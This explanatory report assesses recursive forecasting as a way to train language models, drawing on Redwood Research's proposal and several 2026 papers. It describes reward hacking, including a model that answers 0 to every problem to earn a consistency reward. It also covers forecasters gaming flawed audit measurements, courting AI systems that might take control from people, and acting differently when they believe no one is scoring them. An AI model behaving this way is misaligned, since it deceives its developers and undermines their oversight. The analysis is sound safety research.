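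A developer can make the same mistake in the training code by adjusting both forecasts towards each other instead of adjusting only the earlier one. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compared these two approaches on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, where a program estimates its future rewards. The method that adjusted both estimates produced smaller gaps between successive estimates, but was less accurate than the one that adjusted only the earlier estimate. For this reason, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) holds the final score fixed when it trains intermediate scores to match it. *From Drift to Coherence* likewise holds the later answers fixed. This stops training from pulling the later answer towards the earlier one, but doesn't make the later answer correct.

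### Chains with no final outcome

If nobody scores the last forecast against the actual outcome, a model can earn the full reward by answering 50 percent to every question on every date, because the gaps between its forecasts are then all zero. Any other constant answer, such as 3 or 99 percent, would earn the same reward.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the data lack a step that affects later rewards, infinitely many wrong sets of estimates can fit the remaining steps perfectly. Even with complete data, a small gap between successive estimates is weak evidence of accuracy, because errors in the same direction cancel. In a typical set-up with a 1 percent discount per step, an average gap of 1 is compatible with an average error from about 0.5 to 100.

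*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case in a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which received a reward on science problems whenever its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Late in training, it answered 0 regardless of the problem. On one problem, it correctly calculated a mass of sucrose as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

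Not every attempt ends this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without correct answers works. It also lists other failures, such as reinforcing the model's existing preferences or losing the right answer when the majority answer is wrong.

Recursive forecasting avoids the problem only because its chain ends in an outcome. For a question about 2036, that outcome is ten years away, so a developer who began training on such a chain today would have no data that penalised a constant answer until then. The developer could also train on chains that end sooner and hope that honest forecasting carries over to longer ones, but the date in a question about 2036 shows that it has not been resolved, so the model could answer it differently.

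### How a bias builds up

A footnote in the Redwood Research proposal represents a model's slight preference for high numbers as a bonus proportional to the forecast, added to the reward for accuracy. If the bonus is *bp*, where *p* is the forecast, and the accuracy reward is the negative squared distance from the next value, the best forecast is the expected next value plus *b*/2. With *b* = 0.04, October's forecast is 2 percentage points too high. September's forecast predicts October's and adds another 2 points, so it is 4 points too high, and August's is 6 points too high. In a chain of twelve monthly forecasts, the first would be 24 points too high.

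With a logarithmic score the bias grows differently. If *m* is the expected next value, the best answer satisfies

*p* = *m* + *bp*(1 − *p*),

so each step multiplies a small probability by a roughly constant factor. With *b* = 0.2, an event with a 1 percent chance gets 1.2 percent in the last forecast and about 12 percent in a forecast made twelve steps before the result. Long chains with this score would be especially bad for questions about rare disasters.

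Some errors don't accumulate across versions. If the October model can't predict a late swing in the polls, the September model will predict the October forecast without adding another error. A bias builds up only when every version both predicts it in the next forecast and adds to it.

Redwood Research replies that training corrects such a bias because every step produces a visible error and a penalty. It does, but the penalty is small. In the squared-distance example, August's forecast is 6 points too high but only 2 points above September's. Only October's forecast is scored against actual outcomes, and detecting a 2-point bias from yes-or-no results at two standard errors takes about 2,500 questions when the events are near 50 percent. According to the proposal itself, how well training corrects the bias depends on the bias's initial strength and the training's efficiency.

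### Forecasts that affect the result

A forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose that if a public forecast gives a troubled bank a 95 percent chance of surviving, depositors leave their money in and the bank survives 95 percent of the time. If the forecast is 5 percent, they withdraw their money and the bank survives 5 percent of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so rewarding a model only for its score would not favor the forecast that makes the bank more likely to survive.

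Redwood Research gives an example in which several AI companies ask a forecaster whether their competitors will deploy new systems cautiously. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides it can't risk being the only slow one, so they all speed up and the forecast proves accurate.

Any influential forecaster can cause this, with or without a chain. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and another is to build a model that ignores its own influence on people. According to the proposal, both have problems and would need adapting. The developer could also use the model only for forecasts, so that it can't act on the world between forecasts, but that would make it much less useful.

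In a chain, the August forecast can also earn its reward by influencing the September forecast, which is easier than influencing the election. The September model may stay close to the August forecast if it can read it, as Gemma did when it could see its own answers. Keeping earlier forecasts out of later sessions prevents this direct influence, but the later model can still find a published forecast through a news search.

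### Tampering and belief in the reward

The final score depends on a measurement, so a model may score higher by predicting a flawed measurement than by predicting the truth. Redwood Research considers a forecast of which auditing technique will best detect dangerous motives in AI systems. The developers measure success on models they deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster can then score well by recommending whichever technique works on those test models, even if that technique would miss the real danger.

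A more extreme case is a forecast about AI systems taking control from people. Those systems might control the rewards afterwards, so a reward-seeking forecaster would try to give the answers they would reward. The proposed solution is to use the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover. Measuring an event just before the takeover isn't enough, because the last forecaster could still expect rewards from those AI systems soon afterwards. Developers could instead use the method to forecast an early warning sign that would appear long before the takeover, such as a failure of their safeguards.

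The proposal also warns against training another AI system to obtain favourable forecasts, because this would give that system a strong incentive to tamper with whatever the forecasts depend on.

All of these incentives depend on the model believing that the scoring will happen. If it thinks it is being tested and nobody will reward its accuracy, it may go back to writing answers that look good. Redwood Research recommends that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models. It adds that the method might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time.

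That last claim holds if the model optimizes only for accuracy, since a smaller chance of reward leaves the best answer unchanged. It is doubtful if the model also optimizes for something else. With the 0.04 bonus for high numbers, the bias is 2 points per step when the model is sure to be scored for accuracy. If it expects to be scored only one time in ten, accuracy counts for a tenth as much and the bias rises to 20 points.

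### Training on real outcomes

For events a few weeks away, a developer can skip the chain and train on the results of backtests, using questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label*, using Qwen3-32B and 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The model saw only articles published before each forecast date and made four attempts at each question. Training favoured the attempts with the best logarithmic scores.

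A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes from later articles. It never saw the forecasts and was not updated during training. Turtel and colleagues contrast this with rewards from a model that judges answers using the same information the forecaster had, which can pass on the judge's biases.

| Model | Brier score, 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error | Brier score, 500 generated questions | Calibration error |
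|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 22 points | 0.243 | 17 points |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 23 points | 0.248 | 19 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 19 points | 0.226 | 17 points |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 10 points | 0.198 | 6 points |

Training improved the model far more than taking the median of repeated answers did, and the trained model beat a model seven times its size. The forecast periods ranged from days to several weeks, so the results provide little evidence about ten-year questions.

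When questions are still unresolved, training on outcomes has to wait for the results. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stored a model's forecasts at 20:00 each day, looked up the results at 20:30 the next day, and then updated the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds, but the training had to follow the questions' daily cycle.

Developers can also score several dated forecasts directly against the same result, rather than against later forecasts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air this way on 1,028 Polymarket events. On later questions, its Brier score, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. A version trained on only one date per event reached 0.668. Training on several dates lowered the score by 0.072 more than training on one date for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, and by 0.017 more for those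 within three days. Earlier forecasts, which recursive forecasting is meant to improve, therefore gained most, even though the model was not rewarded for matching later ones. Part of the gain may come from more varied training data, since the model trained on several dates saw nearly four times as many combinations of event and date.

Training on real outcomes does not guarantee honest forecasts either, because details of the training method can change which answer earns the highest reward. A common method compares several attempts at a question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance and the attempts cluster near 20 percent. Their Brier scores vary about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so after the division, cases where it happens get only a quarter as much weight as cases where it doesn't. The most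 rewarded answer then falls to about 6 percent. Ye and colleagues derived this effect and found that removing the division improved the probabilities and left the share of correct top answers about the same.

The choice of score matters too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model separately with each of five scores that all reward honesty in theory. The model's calibration error fell from 11 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the score. Each main result came from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

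A single result can also reward bad reasoning. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that models may learn to write explanations that fit what happened instead of weighing the evidence available at the time. *ForecastCompass* (2026) has an agent review its own forecasts after the results are known and learn from the review. The agent can check its forecasts against what happened, but hindsight bias can still affect the lessons it draws.

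Recursive forecasting's one clear advantage over training on outcomes is that it gives feedback on long-range questions before they resolve. The proposal includes no experiments. A fair test would use questions that take a year to resolve, train one model by recursive forecasting and another on outcomes, and compare their forecasts from the first month. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training on outcomes also made related forecasts more consistent, although the training did not reward consistency. Outcome training might also make a model's earlier and later forecasts more consistent.

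### When the check is only a measurement

An evaluator can avoid several of these problems by recording the comparison without rewarding it. The system then has no incentive to settle on a constant answer. A preference for high numbers also doesn't build up, because each forecast is about the event rather than the next forecast.

Self-fulfilling forecasts affect measurement as much as they affect training. If the council publishes a 30 percent chance that the tram line will open on time and the contractor responds by moving its workers elsewhere, the first forecast will have caused the later one to agree with it. Published forecasts can also end up in a successor model's training data. The evaluator should keep the forecasts used for the check private until the later judgment is complete.

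Tampering and disbelief matter less because the check offers no reward. Both become bigger concerns again if the model suspects that its results will affect whether developers keep it in use or how they train the next version.

Developers can also turn this measurement into a target without training a model. If a developer tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap between January's and June's forecasts, the developer has selected for forecasts that change little. Developers can use the gaps to decide which forecasts to investigate, but they should choose between prompts and models by their scores on resolved questions.
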